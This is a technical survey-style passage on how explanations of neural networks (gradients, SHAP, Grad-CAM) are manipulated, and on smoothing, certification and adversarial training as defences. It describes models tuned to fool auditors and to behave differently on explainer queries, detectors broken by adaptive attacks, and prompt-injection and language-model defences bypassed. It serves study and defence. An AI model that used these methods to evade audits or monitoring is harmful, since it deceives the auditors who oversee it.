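# Defences and verification checks for detecting manipulated explanations of neural networks

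## How explanations are made, how they are manipulated, and what a defence must withstand

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Training sets the strengths of the connections between units, called weights. A network may have many millions of weights, so nobody can tell by reading them why it labels a photograph "dog" or rejects an application. Researchers have therefore developed methods that summarise what a trained network does in a form people can read, such as a score for each input feature, a coloured map laid over a picture, or a synthetic image of what one unit responds to. These summaries are called post-hoc explanations because they are produced after training and leave the network unchanged. Clinicians use them to check diagnoses, and engineers use them to find faults. Auditors,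 meaning people or organisations that use explanations to judge a model someone else made, look for reliance on race, sex or some other improper basis.

An explanation is the output of a computation that people can tamper with. Two surveys cover these attacks. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, describe the ten most common attacks in one notation and pair them with the defences then available. Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK*, classify attacks by what the attacker can change and what the attacker wants. They found that defences for explanations were scarce compared with defences for predictions.

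### What the explanations compute

Most of the attacks concern attributions. An attribution is a score for each input feature or pixel, giving how much it contributed to one prediction; drawn on an image, it is a heatmap. The simplest attribution is a gradient. Write $f(x)$ for the score that the network gives to a class on an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. Then

$$g(f,x) = \nabla_x f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\right),$$

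so each feature receives the rate at which the class score would rise if that feature rose slightly. For a toy lending model with $f = 3 \times \text{income} - 2 \times \text{debt}$, the gradient is $(3, -2)$ for every applicant. In a neural network the slopes differ from one input to the next, and the method computes them afresh each time. A saliency map is the same thing with the signs dropped.

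A gradient measures the slope only at the input itself, and that slope can vanish for a feature that matters a great deal. Suppose the score rises with income up to an income of 1 and is flat from there on. An applicant with an income of 2 gets a gradient of zero for income, although income earned the whole score. Integrated Gradients repairs this by adding up the slopes along a straight line from a neutral baseline input $x^0$ (a black image, say) to the real input:

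$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x^0 + \beta(x - x^0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\beta .$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so income gets its full credit of 1.

Grad-CAM builds its heatmap from a late layer of an image network, which holds a stack of coarse maps. Each map is active where some pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. If a map that is active over a dog's head has a large positive weight and a map that is active over the grass has a weight near zero, the heatmap highlights the head.

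LIME and SHAP work from the outside. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, collects the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. Take a film review that a classifier rates as negative. If the copies without the word "dreadful" come out much more positive, and the copies without "the" come out the same, "dreadful" gets a large negative coefficient and "the" gets almost none. SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Let $v_S$ be the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all features. Feature $j$ gets

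$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{F}\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|\mathcal{F}|-|S|-1)!}{|\mathcal{F}|!}\,\big[v_{S\cup\{j\}} - v_S\big],$$

which is its average effect over all orders in which one could reveal the features. Say the expected output is 0.5 with nothing known, 0.8 with income known, 0.4 with debt known and 0.6 with both. Income adds 0.3 if revealed first and 0.2 if revealed second, so its share is 0.25. Debt takes away 0.1 or 0.2, so its share is −0.15. The shares sum to 0.1, the distance from 0.5 to 0.6.

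Two further kinds of explanation concern a unit of the network instead of a prediction. A feature visualisation is an image synthesised by optimisation to activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. The procedure is gradient ascent on the input: start from noise, compute how each pixel affects the unit's activation $a(x)$, step in that direction, and repeat,

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x a(x_t),$$

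where $\eta$ is the step size. For a unit that responds to dogs' snouts, the image may fill up with snout-like shapes. Top-activating examples answer the same question with real pictures. One runs a dataset through the network, records the unit's activation on every image and keeps the highest. Nine photographs of dogs' faces at the top of the list suggest a dog-face unit.

Gradients, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and feature visualisation require white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model's weights and structure. LIME and SHAP only need to submit inputs and read outputs. Top-activating examples use only real data, whereas LIME, SHAP and feature visualisation run the network on off-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data it receives in use. Several attacks rely on the fact that a model can behave differently on these inputs than on real data.

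### Who can tamper, and where

Input manipulation is a small change to one input that alters its explanation without changing the model. Baniecki and Biecek credit the first attack of this kind to Amirata Ghorbani, Abubakar Abid and James Zou. They write it as a change from $x$ to $x'$ that keeps the prediction nearly the same, $f(x) \approx f(x')$, but changes the explanation, $g(f,x) \neq g(f,x')$. For example, adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a smooth score changes the score by at most 0.01 but its slope by as much as 10. A tiny step along $x$ can then reverse a gradient explanation while barely changing the prediction.

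Anyone who supplies or handles the input can attempt this kind of attack, including an applicant, a data vendor or someone with access to a hospital's image archive. Most early attacks also required access to the model's weights, so outsiders could not carry them out. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attack that needs only the model's predictions and explanations. In the paper's example, a clinician receives a correct diagnosis with a falsified explanation, looks for the cause in the wrong place and prescribes the wrong treatment.

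Their comparison with random noise matters as much for a defender as the attack does. At one mid-range setting, measured on DeepLIFT SHAP (a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks), the attack changed the explanations of a standard image network, ResNet-18, by 66.9%, while random noise at the matching setting changed them by 58.1%. On a transformer, a newer type of network, the figures were 129.3% and 68.7%. (The percentage is the total change over all pixels relative to the original explanation, so it can exceed 100.) On ResNet-18, then, most of the change came from fragility that random noise would also have exposed. A check that treats an unstable explanation as a sign of tampering will therefore raise many false alarms over ordinary noise.

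Model manipulation alters a model's weights or structure to change its explanations while keeping its ordinary behaviour nearly the same. The attacker can be the developer, a contractor who trains the model, or a stranger who posts a model for others to download. Noppel and Wressnegger give two versions of the constraint on the attacker. In one, the manipulated model's test accuracy is at most a small $\epsilon$ below that of an unmanipulated model. In the other, the two models give the same answer on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs. An auditor who tests only predictions will therefore find nothing wrong.

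Explanations can be manipulated because training data constrain a model only where there are data. Suppose the second feature is zero in every real record, like a corner pixel that is always black. The models $f = x_1$ and $f' = x_1 + 5x_2$ then agree on every real record, yet the gradient of $f'$ makes the irrelevant feature look five times as important as the one that decides the outcome. Real attacks exploit the same freedom in far more dimensions. Researchers have swapped the explanations of two classes, made a model produce the same heatmap for all inputs, and planted backdoors that alter explanations only when a trigger, such as a small sticker, appears in the image. Other manipulated models contain a component that distinguishes an explainer's queries from real records and returns innocuous outputs for the queries, and some produce feature visualisations unrelated to what a unit does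 on natural images. The attacker's aim is usually to pass an audit, so that a lender, for example, can keep using a profitable but unlawful criterion while the explanations point to income.

In false reporting, whoever computes the explanation hands over a different one, without needing to change the input or the model. A company that answers customers through a remote service can take the decision from its real model and the explanation from a fair-looking substitute, which is a form of what researchers call fairwashing. Noppel and Wressnegger class this as system manipulation and consider it the strongest position an attacker can hold. They point out that the predictions match the original model's perfectly because they come from it. In one variant, the company keeps a collection of unbiased substitutes and, for each customer, explains one that agrees with the real decision. Baniecki and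 Biecek describe experiments in which users needed an impractically large number of queries to catch such a service. They also list attacks that leave the model and explanation method alone and select or alter the data averaged to produce a global explanation, which describes the model's overall behaviour. Whoever computes the explanation is also well placed to carry out these attacks.

A provider may not even need to lie outright. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) presents the provider as a party with opposed interests, who wants an accurate model and explanations that neither the person affected nor an examiner can contest. Because there is no uniquely correct explanation to compare with the provider's, the provider can try different methods and settings until one gives a convenient answer, without optimising against any explanation method.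 This limits what a technical defence can achieve, since there may be no answer to whether a heatmap is the best account of a decision. But it is still a question of fact whether the heatmap is the output of a stated method, with stated settings, on the deployed model, and a provider can be caught making a false claim about this.

Readers offer little protection against manipulated explanations. Baniecki and Biecek describe a study in which 140 crowdworkers made 3,500 judgements about whether a model had classified a text correctly. For some judgements they saw manipulated explanations, which deceived many of the workers.

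Even an untampered explanation does not answer every question an auditor may have. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two loan applicants who differ only in the protected group they belong to. Both get the loan, so the model passes a test of outcomes, even though it penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. Popoola and Sheppard argue that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair, because whether group membership drives the reasoning is a causal question, which observed inputs and outputs cannot answer without causal assumptions. If they are right, a perfect defence against manipulation would give the auditor sound evidence, but not enough to certify that the model's reasoning is fair.

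### What the attacker keeps and what the attacker changes

Noppel and Wressnegger also divide attacks, whatever their route, by whether the attacker preserves or alters the prediction and whether the attacker preserves or alters the explanation. A prediction-preserving attack changes only the explanation, as with the lender who hides a criterion. An explanation-preserving attack changes only the prediction, so that a stop sign misread as a speed limit comes with an ordinary-looking heatmap and arouses no suspicion. A dual attack changes both, for example to misclassify an image and draw the analyst's eye away from the patch that caused the error.

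Attackers who alter explanations also differ in how exact they need to be. Some only want the important features to drop out of the top ranks, while others want to produce a specific false heatmap. For attacks with a specific target, researchers often report a fooling rate, which is the share of explanations that the attack brings close enough to the target to count as fooled. An attack with a low fooling rate for one target may still have made the explanations incorrect.

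These goals pull defences in different directions. The natural promise to make against a prediction-preserving attacker is stability: for every $x'$ within a distance $\delta$ of $x$ that receives the same predicted class,

$$d\big(g(f,x),\, g(f,x')\big) \le \epsilon,$$

where $d$ measures how different two explanations are. The condition about the class makes this useless against a dual attacker, who changes the class and so steps outside the promise. One can drop the condition and demand stable explanations for all nearby inputs. But then the defence does an explanation-preserving attacker's work, since it guarantees that the heatmap will stay calm while the prediction flips. Requiring the explanation to jump whenever the class changes would expose that attacker, and would help a dual attacker who is content with any large change. Noppel and Wressnegger call this a dilemma for the defender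 and leave open how far it can be resolved. In practice it means that the claim "this method makes explanations robust" is incomplete until it names the attack it is robust to.

### The attacker who has read the defence

An adaptive attacker knows the defence in use and optimises against it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gave the definition the field has kept, in which the attack is built after the defence is fully specified and is restricted only by the threat model, which may limit how far an image can be altered. Such an attacker is realistic for explanations, because an auditor who publishes a procedure, as a regulator probably must, reveals it to every developer who will face it. A developer who trains the model can then include passing the audit in the training objective.

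Evidence on how much attackers gain from knowing a defence comes mainly from the related problem of adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a model misclassifies. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested each of ten published detectors against attackers with no, partial and full knowledge of it. One detector caught 98.5% of the attacks on images of handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it. The same basic attack, when aimed at the defended model, succeeded every time with alterations only about 10% larger. All ten detectors failed in this way, though some made attacks slightly harder on simple data.

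A year later Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single leading conference. Seven appeared strong because of what the paper's title calls obfuscated gradients. They disrupted the gradients that attacks follow, so standard attacks failed to find harmful inputs that were still as close by as ever. Attacks designed to get round this defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. The other two, both forms of training on adversarial examples, kept the more modest robustness that their designers had claimed. An adaptive test therefore separates defences that remove a weakness from those that conceal it. It cannot prove that a defence is safe, because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, a defender has to rule out every attack that an attacker might use.

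Researchers partly learned this lesson. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They circumvented all thirteen defences they picked, most of which had come with adaptive tests. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without reworking it for their own. The value of an adaptive test therefore depends on how hard the tester tries to break the defence, and a defence's designer has little incentive to try hard.

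The pattern has persisted in newer fields. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve recent defences for language models, with success rates above 90% against most of them. Most had originally been reported to hold attack success rates near zero. On prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that a language model reads, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that the defences with the best results on fixed attacks let through up to 50.0% of adaptive ones. On privacy, *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) measured how well an attacker can infer what was in a training set, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. One defence reduced the naive attack's score to 0.548, but attacks redesigned around the defence scored between 0.653 and 0.694.

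None of these studies attacked a defence of explanations, so their results apply to explanations only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, since the attacker again runs an optimisation against a known procedure. The defender has some advantage, because the attacker must change the explanation while keeping the prediction steady, which is more constraining than only causing a wrong label. For a related reason, Noppel and Wressnegger expected methods that remove adversarial changes from an input to work against attacks on explanations too, but they knew of no one who had tested this. Baniecki and Biecek found that, as of 2023, no published defence clearly addressed some classes of attack, including backdoors and data poisoning. With so little testing of any kind, a good score against attacks designed without the defence in mind mainly shows that the defence works against attackers who don't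 know about it.

### Hardening, alarms and the arithmetic of rare manipulation

Some defences, such as smoothing an attribution or training a model whose gradients vary gradually, make an explanation harder to change. Their strength depends on how far an attacker can still change the explanation and how much effort that takes. Other defences leave the explanation as it is and raise an alarm if it or the underlying model looks wrong. Their performance depends on both the detection rate, which is the share of manipulated explanations or models they flag, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of unmanipulated ones they flag.

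An auditor needs to know the chance that a flagged explanation was actually manipulated, which depends on how common manipulation is as well as on the check's detection and false alarm rates. If 10 of 1,000 explanations are manipulated, a check with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate would flag 9 of the 10, along with about 49 of the 990 unmanipulated explanations. Only 9 of the roughly 58 alarms would be real, so an accusation based on the alarm alone would be wrong more than four times out of five.

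This result depends mostly on the false alarm rate. If that rate were cut to 0.5%, the check would flag about 14 explanations, 9 of them manipulated. Carlini and Wagner found that on small colour photographs, two of the detectors they studied reached 70% detection only with a false alarm rate of 40%, though the designers had made no claims about such data. At those rates, the check would flag about 400 of the same 1,000 explanations, of which only 7 would be manipulated.

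An auditor examining a single model can apply the same reasoning, starting from how likely manipulation seemed before the check. If it seemed 1% likely, an alarm from the check with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate raises that to about 15%. If a whistleblower's complaint had already made it 30% likely, the same alarm raises it to nearly 89%. Alarms are therefore most useful when the auditor has an independent reason to suspect manipulation.

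Adaptive attackers also make a clean result less informative. When attackers do not know the check, only 1 of the roughly 940 unflagged explanations is manipulated, so a clean result is reassuring. If attackers adapt and the detection rate falls to 10%, the check still raises about 50 alarms, nearly all of them false, but it misses 9 of the 10 manipulated explanations. These make up about 1% of the unflagged explanations, almost the same share as before the check.

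## Smoothing an attribution over nearby inputs

Smoothing replaces the gradient at a single input with an average over nearby inputs, so the small input changes used to manipulate explanations barely alter the result. It makes the explanation more robust without retraining the model.

### Why gradients change so easily

Many image networks use ReLU units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leave positive inputs unchanged and set negative ones to zero. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at $z = 0$, so a network of ReLUs is piecewise linear. Its gradient is constant within each linear piece and can change completely at the boundary between two pieces, although the score is continuous there.

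One variable is enough to show the problem. Take

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.01).$$

The score is zero up to $x = 0$, rises with slope 1 until $x = 0.01$, and then falls with slope −1. It is 0.005 at both $x = 0.005$ and $x = 0.015$, but the gradient changes from 1 to −1 between them, so a step of 0.01 reverses the explanation without changing the output.

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) showed that small changes to a photograph can manipulate the heatmaps of real networks. For each of six attribution methods, the researchers altered 100 randomly chosen photographs so that each one's heatmap would match that of an unrelated photograph. For example, a picture of a dog received the heatmap of a picture of a cat. The alterations were hardly visible, every classification stayed the same, and the network's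 output typically changed by about a thousandth. One of the six methods was Integrated Gradients, which averages slopes along a line from a baseline, so this averaging gave no real protection.

### The curvature bound

Dombrowski and colleagues traced the weakness to the curvature of the score's contours. If the score is pictured as the height of a landscape, points of equal height form a contour line, and the gradient points straight uphill, at right angles to that line. An attacker who wants to keep the score fixed has to move along the contour, and the more sharply it bends, the faster the gradient changes direction. A step of length 1 along a circular contour turns the gradient by about half a degree if the radius is 100, and by about 115 degrees if the radius is 0.5.

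With many inputs the contour becomes a surface $S$, the set of all inputs with the same score. Let $n(x) = \nabla f(x)/\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert$ be the gradient rescaled to length 1, which leaves the relative importance of the pixels as it was. The principal curvatures of $S$ measure how fast $n$ turns as one moves along the surface in different directions. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest of them in absolute value anywhere in the neighbourhood, then for two inputs $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface

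$$\lVert n(p) - n(p_0)\rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_S(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d_S(p, p_0),$$

where $d_S$ is the length of the shortest path between them along $S$. The first inequality multiplies the fastest possible rate of turning by the distance travelled. The second applies to networks that use a rounded version of the ReLU called softplus,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right),$$

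which comes closer to the ReLU as $\beta$ grows. The bend in each softplus unit sharpens in proportion to $\beta$, and so does the limit on the curvature of $S$. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights, and the proof requires that the gradient never shrink below some fixed length in the neighbourhood.

The bound gives no guarantee for a ReLU network, which has creases where the curvature is infinite. Even for a smooth network, two images that look alike can lie far apart along a winding surface, and the bound grows with that distance. Two vectors of length 1 can never differ by more than 2, so the bound is informative only when $\beta C d_S$ is below 2. But $C$ contains products of weight sizes across all the layers, which can be enormous in a deep network. The bound is therefore a reason to lower $\beta$, but it doesn't show how safe any particular heatmap then becomes.

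### SmoothGrad and softplus smoothing

The older remedy had a different purpose. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, wanted to remove the speckle that makes gradient heatmaps hard to read. Their method adds random noise to the input many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy, and averages:

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

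*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) gives the usual standard deviation $\sigma$ as 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and Dombrowski and colleagues put the usual number of copies at 10 to 50.

In the one-variable example, a noisy copy of $x$ is above 0 with probability $\Phi(x/\sigma)$ and above 0.01 with probability $\Phi((x-0.01)/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The average slope is therefore $\Phi(x/\sigma) - 2\,\Phi((x - 0.01)/\sigma)$. For $\sigma = 0.5$, this is about −0.488 at $x = 0.005$ and −0.496 at $x = 0.015$. Smoothing therefore reduces the change in the explanation caused by the attacker's step from 2 to about 0.008.

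The honest answer has changed as well. At $x = 0.005$ the true slope is 1, and the smoothed attribution has the opposite sign although nobody has attacked anything. Less noise distorts less and protects less:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Attribution at 0.005 | Attribution at 0.015 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.002 | 0.98 | −0.99 | 1.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | −0.45 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | −0.488 | −0.496 | 0.008 |

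Whether −0.49 is a worse answer than 1 depends on the use. The average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average score, so SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, and on a scale of 0.5 this function is flat on one side of zero and falling on the other. If $x$ is the brightness of a pixel, a bump 0.02 wide is probably an accident of training, and losing it does no harm. If $x$ is an applicant's debt ratio and the bump is a cut-off that the lender applies, the blur removes what the auditor was looking for. *On the Robustness of Explanations of Deep Neural Network Models* (Jyoti, Ganesh and colleagues, 2022) lists stability and fidelity, meaning how well an explanation reflects the model's behaviour, as separate properties. Smoothing improves stability but may reduce fidelity.

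The added noise also introduces an error. Pixel values have a fixed range, and noise often pushes a nearly black pixel below the minimum. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad's heatmaps to such impossible samples and puts their share as high as 12.62%. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends clipping the noisy copies to the valid range. This avoids the impossible values, but the copies still look unlike ordinary photographs.

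Dombrowski and colleagues proposed β-smoothing, a method that takes less computation. The original network makes the prediction, and a copy with softplus in place of every ReLU produces the heatmap. They found that a $\beta$ of around 1 works well. In the one-variable example, $\beta = 1$ gives slopes of −0.496 and −0.499.

For a network with a single layer, they proved that the two remedies are nearly the same. Averaging the gradient of $\mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top x)$ over noise with the bell-shaped density

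$$p_\beta(\epsilon) = \frac{\beta}{\left(e^{\beta\epsilon/2} + e^{-\beta\epsilon/2}\right)^2}$$

gives exactly the gradient of a softplus unit with parameter $\beta/\lVert w\rVert$. This density is close to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about $1.7/\beta$, so lowering $\beta$ does the same work as widening SmoothGrad's noise. The proof does not extend to deeper networks, where the evidence is that both methods produce similar-looking, less speckled maps. β-smoothing needs one pass forward and one back through the network, whereas SmoothGrad needs a pair of passes for every noisy copy.

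Both methods undid the manipulations described above. As Dombrowski and colleagues lowered $\beta$, or raised $\sigma$, the heatmap of a manipulated image became less like the attacker's target and more like the original heatmap. But the attacker had designed those images to change the unsmoothed heatmap, so the result only shows that smoothing works against an attacker who does not know about it.

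### Certified smoothing

A certificate is a proof that covers every alteration up to a stated size, including those made by attacks not yet devised. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, gave a certificate for the $K$ brightest pixels of an honest heatmap. It gives a minimum number of these pixels that must remain among the $K$ brightest after any alteration of size up to $\rho$. The size of an alteration is its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

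Their method, Sparsified SmoothGrad, makes noisy copies as before. In each copy's gradient map it sets a fixed fraction of the pixels, those with the largest values, to 1 and the rest to 0. It then averages the maps, so a pixel's score $h$ is the share of noisy copies in which it counts as important. Levine and colleagues proved that pixel $a$ keeps at least as high a score as pixel $b$, whatever the attacker does within the limit, if

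$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(h_a) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge h_b .$$

This is because altering the image by $\rho$ shifts the distribution of noisy copies by only $\rho$. When the distribution is much wider than the shift, the old and new distributions mostly overlap, so no score can change much. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.03$, a pixel that scores 0.80 is certain to stay ranked above every pixel that scores below about 0.70.

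To turn this into a count, suppose that $K = 100$, the 90th pixel scores 0.80 and the 110th scores 0.70. If the attacker removed eleven pixels from the top 100, eleven others would have to replace them, and at least one of these would come from rank 111 or lower. The original top 90 would still score higher than that pixel, so they would also remain in the top 100, and at most ten pixels could have dropped out. The attacker therefore cannot remove eleven, and the certificate guarantees that at least 90 of the original top 100 remain.

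The calculation assumes exact averages, and estimating them takes a lot of computation. For an ImageNet photograph of the usual size, which has 150,528 pixel values, Levine and colleagues could use 50 noisy copies to guarantee each score only to within 0.395, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 95% confidence. They used 8,192 copies to reduce the error to 0.031, so one certified heatmap takes 8,192 gradient computations, compared with one for a plain heatmap. Even then, they could not get a useful certificate for ordinary SmoothGrad, so they introduced the step that turns each map into ones and zeros.

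The certified alterations are also very small. On ImageNet, the paper's certificates are for $\rho = 0.03$, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Digital images usually have 256 levels per colour, and changing 59 of the 150,528 values by one level exceeds the certified limit. Changing every value by one level, which a viewer would not notice, gives an alteration with a norm of about 1.5, fifty times the certified size.

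Levine and colleagues' theorem holds for any function with values between 0 and 1, and it does not require the predicted class to stay the same. The heatmap therefore stays nearly the same even when a small change to the input flips the prediction, which is one side of the dilemma that Noppel and Wressnegger described.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, extended the guarantee to other measures of an alteration's size, including a cap on the change to any single pixel value, which is a common way to keep an alteration invisible. Their method ranks the pixels for each noisy copy, awards points by rank and averages the points across copies. It also adapts the shape of the noise to the kind of alteration expected. They reported about 10% better robustness than Sparsified SmoothGrad, and twice the robustness when very little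 computing power was available.

A single overlap figure for a whole image leaves a reader unsure which pixels to trust. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. They label the top $K\%$ of pixels in every noisy copy's heatmap "important" and the rest "not important". If a pixel gets the same label in more than a share $\tau$ of the copies, the method certifies that label against any alteration with an L2 norm below

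$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

and otherwise it abstains. The procedure needs only the heatmaps, so it works with any attribution method. Anani and colleagues applied it to twelve methods on five ImageNet classifiers. The best balance of certified pixels, correct location and faithfulness to the model came from LRP, which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, and RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes.

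Large certificates are hard to get because the formula requires a lot of noise for a large radius. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.75$, the radius is about 0.17. To cover a change of one level in every pixel value of a standard ImageNet photograph at the same $\tau$, $\sigma$ would have to be about 2.3, more than twice the whole range from black to white. A stricter $\tau$ of 0.99 would reduce this to 0.65, but that is still enough noise to obscure most photographs, and the method would abstain on more pixels.

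*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) concerns explanations that select a subset of features. Its method certifies that revealing further features will not change the prediction made from that subset. Adding noise to the features cannot provide this guarantee, so the method multiplies them by a random mask that switches some of them off.

### An attacker who optimises through the smoothing

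An attacker can run the smoothing procedure too. Dombrowski and colleagues tested this with 100 attacks each on unsmoothed, SmoothGrad and β-smoothed heatmaps. Attacks on the smoothed heatmaps mostly ended further from the target, and required changes to the input that were at least as visible. β-smoothing helped for all six attribution methods. They compared it with SmoothGrad on two of these, plain gradients and LRP, and SmoothGrad gave comparable protection.

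This is stronger evidence than most defences have, but it has gaps. The attacks all tried to produce a specific false heatmap, which is harder than only hiding the true evidence. For five of the six methods, the attacks on β-smoothed heatmaps also ran for at most 500 steps, whereas most attacks on plain heatmaps ran for 1,500. Attacks on smooth functions may need fewer steps, but as with the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, the designers' own test cannot rule out a stronger attack.

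Levine and colleagues tested attacks with the easier goal of pushing the brightest pixels out of the top quarter of the heatmap, using small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Turning heatmaps into ones and zeros removes the gradients an attack would use, so a test on that version might have measured only the kind of obstruction that Athalye and colleagues warned about. Levine and colleagues therefore attacked a relaxed version with usable gradients. It was significantly more robust than ordinary SmoothGrad, but no better than a variant that averages the squared gradients, for which the certificates are practically zero. The certificate therefore did not predict which method would be more robust in practice, and it was far too cautious for alterations of the size tested.

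Their attacker was also limited, because it computed its alterations on a separately trained substitute network and used only 512 noisy copies when the defence averaged 8,192. An attacker with white-box access and more computing power might do better.

The protection smoothing gives also depends on whether the attacker knows the random draws. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) describes attacks on a smoothed classifier that work back through the noise, assuming the attacker knows the random seed. With a fixed seed and 50 copies, an attacker can tailor an alteration to exactly those copies. An auditor who draws fresh noise forces the attacker to move the average over all possible noise, which is harder, but keeping the seed secret gives no other protection.

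These 2019 experiments still seem to be the main direct tests of smoothed attributions against an attacker who knows about the smoothing. Recent work mostly builds on smoothing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the mathematical fix for manipulated inputs as a limit on how fast an explanation can change, and SmoothGrad as an approximation to it. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) places a smoothing filter inside the network and combines it with adversarial training, which exposes the model to altered inputs while it learns. The resulting heatmaps were more stable, and 65 participants rated them as more trustworthy, but such ratings don't measure resistance to manipulation.

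### When the attacker controls the model

This section has so far assumed that the attacker can change only the input. That assumption is reasonable for a hospital that trusts its own classifier but not every image it receives. It fails for an auditor examining a lender's model, because the lender controls how the model behaves on all the nearby inputs over which the smoothing averages.

The earlier model $f' = x_1 + 5x_2$ exaggerates $x_2$, a feature that is zero in every real record. Its gradient is $(1, 5)$ everywhere, so averaging over noise gives $(1, 5)$ again. The surfaces of equal score are flat, so the curvature is zero and the bound of Dombrowski and colleagues holds, but the explanation is misleading even though it is stable.

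*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) describes this freedom in general form. Real data lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs, and one can extend a function from that surface to the whole space with any choice of slopes at right angles to the surface. Smoothing still removes some manipulations, such as those that reverse the gradient only very close to the real data. A manipulation survives only if it extends across the region where the noisy copies lie.

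That may take the attacker little effort. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and 150,528 pixel values, a noisy copy is about 78 away from the original photograph, whereas a copy with every value changed by one level is only 1.5 away. SmoothGrad therefore measures the model almost entirely on off-distribution inputs, and testing accuracy on ordinary photographs does not constrain how the model behaves there.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained networks to give false or uninformative heatmaps across the whole ImageNet validation set, rather than for one image at a time. The networks lost only about 2% in accuracy. A network manipulated to fool one attribution method often fooled others.

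In one version, the heatmap highlighted the frame of every picture. A heatmap that hardly depends on the image hardly changes when someone alters the image, so such a network could receive excellent certificates. The method of Anani and colleagues could certify the pixels along the frame as robustly important. The certificate would be valid, because it covers only changes to the input.

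## Training a model so that altered inputs cannot change its explanations

A developer can retrain the model so that its heatmaps stay steady when someone alters the input, whereas smoothing changes only the explanation method. The usual tool is adversarial training, which researchers devised to protect predictions.

### Training on the worst case

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model and teach it to classify the altered inputs correctly. Written as one problem inside another, the aim is

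$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ is the correct label, and the loss $\ell$ is large when the model gives that label a low probability. The inner maximisation looks for the alteration $\delta$, within a limit $\varepsilon$, that does the most damage. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. Training alternates between the two. It holds the weights fixed while it moves the image a few small steps in the direction that raises the loss, then holds the altered image fixed and updates the weights.

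Nothing in this formula mentions explanations, and it can overlook them. The ripple $0.01\sin(1000x)$ from the first section, for example, hardly registers in the worst-case loss, although it makes the slope swing widely. The explanation-aware version adds a penalty for such swings:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \Big\{\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big) + \lambda\, d\big(g(f_\theta,x+\delta),\, g(f_\theta,x)\big)\Big\}\Big].$$

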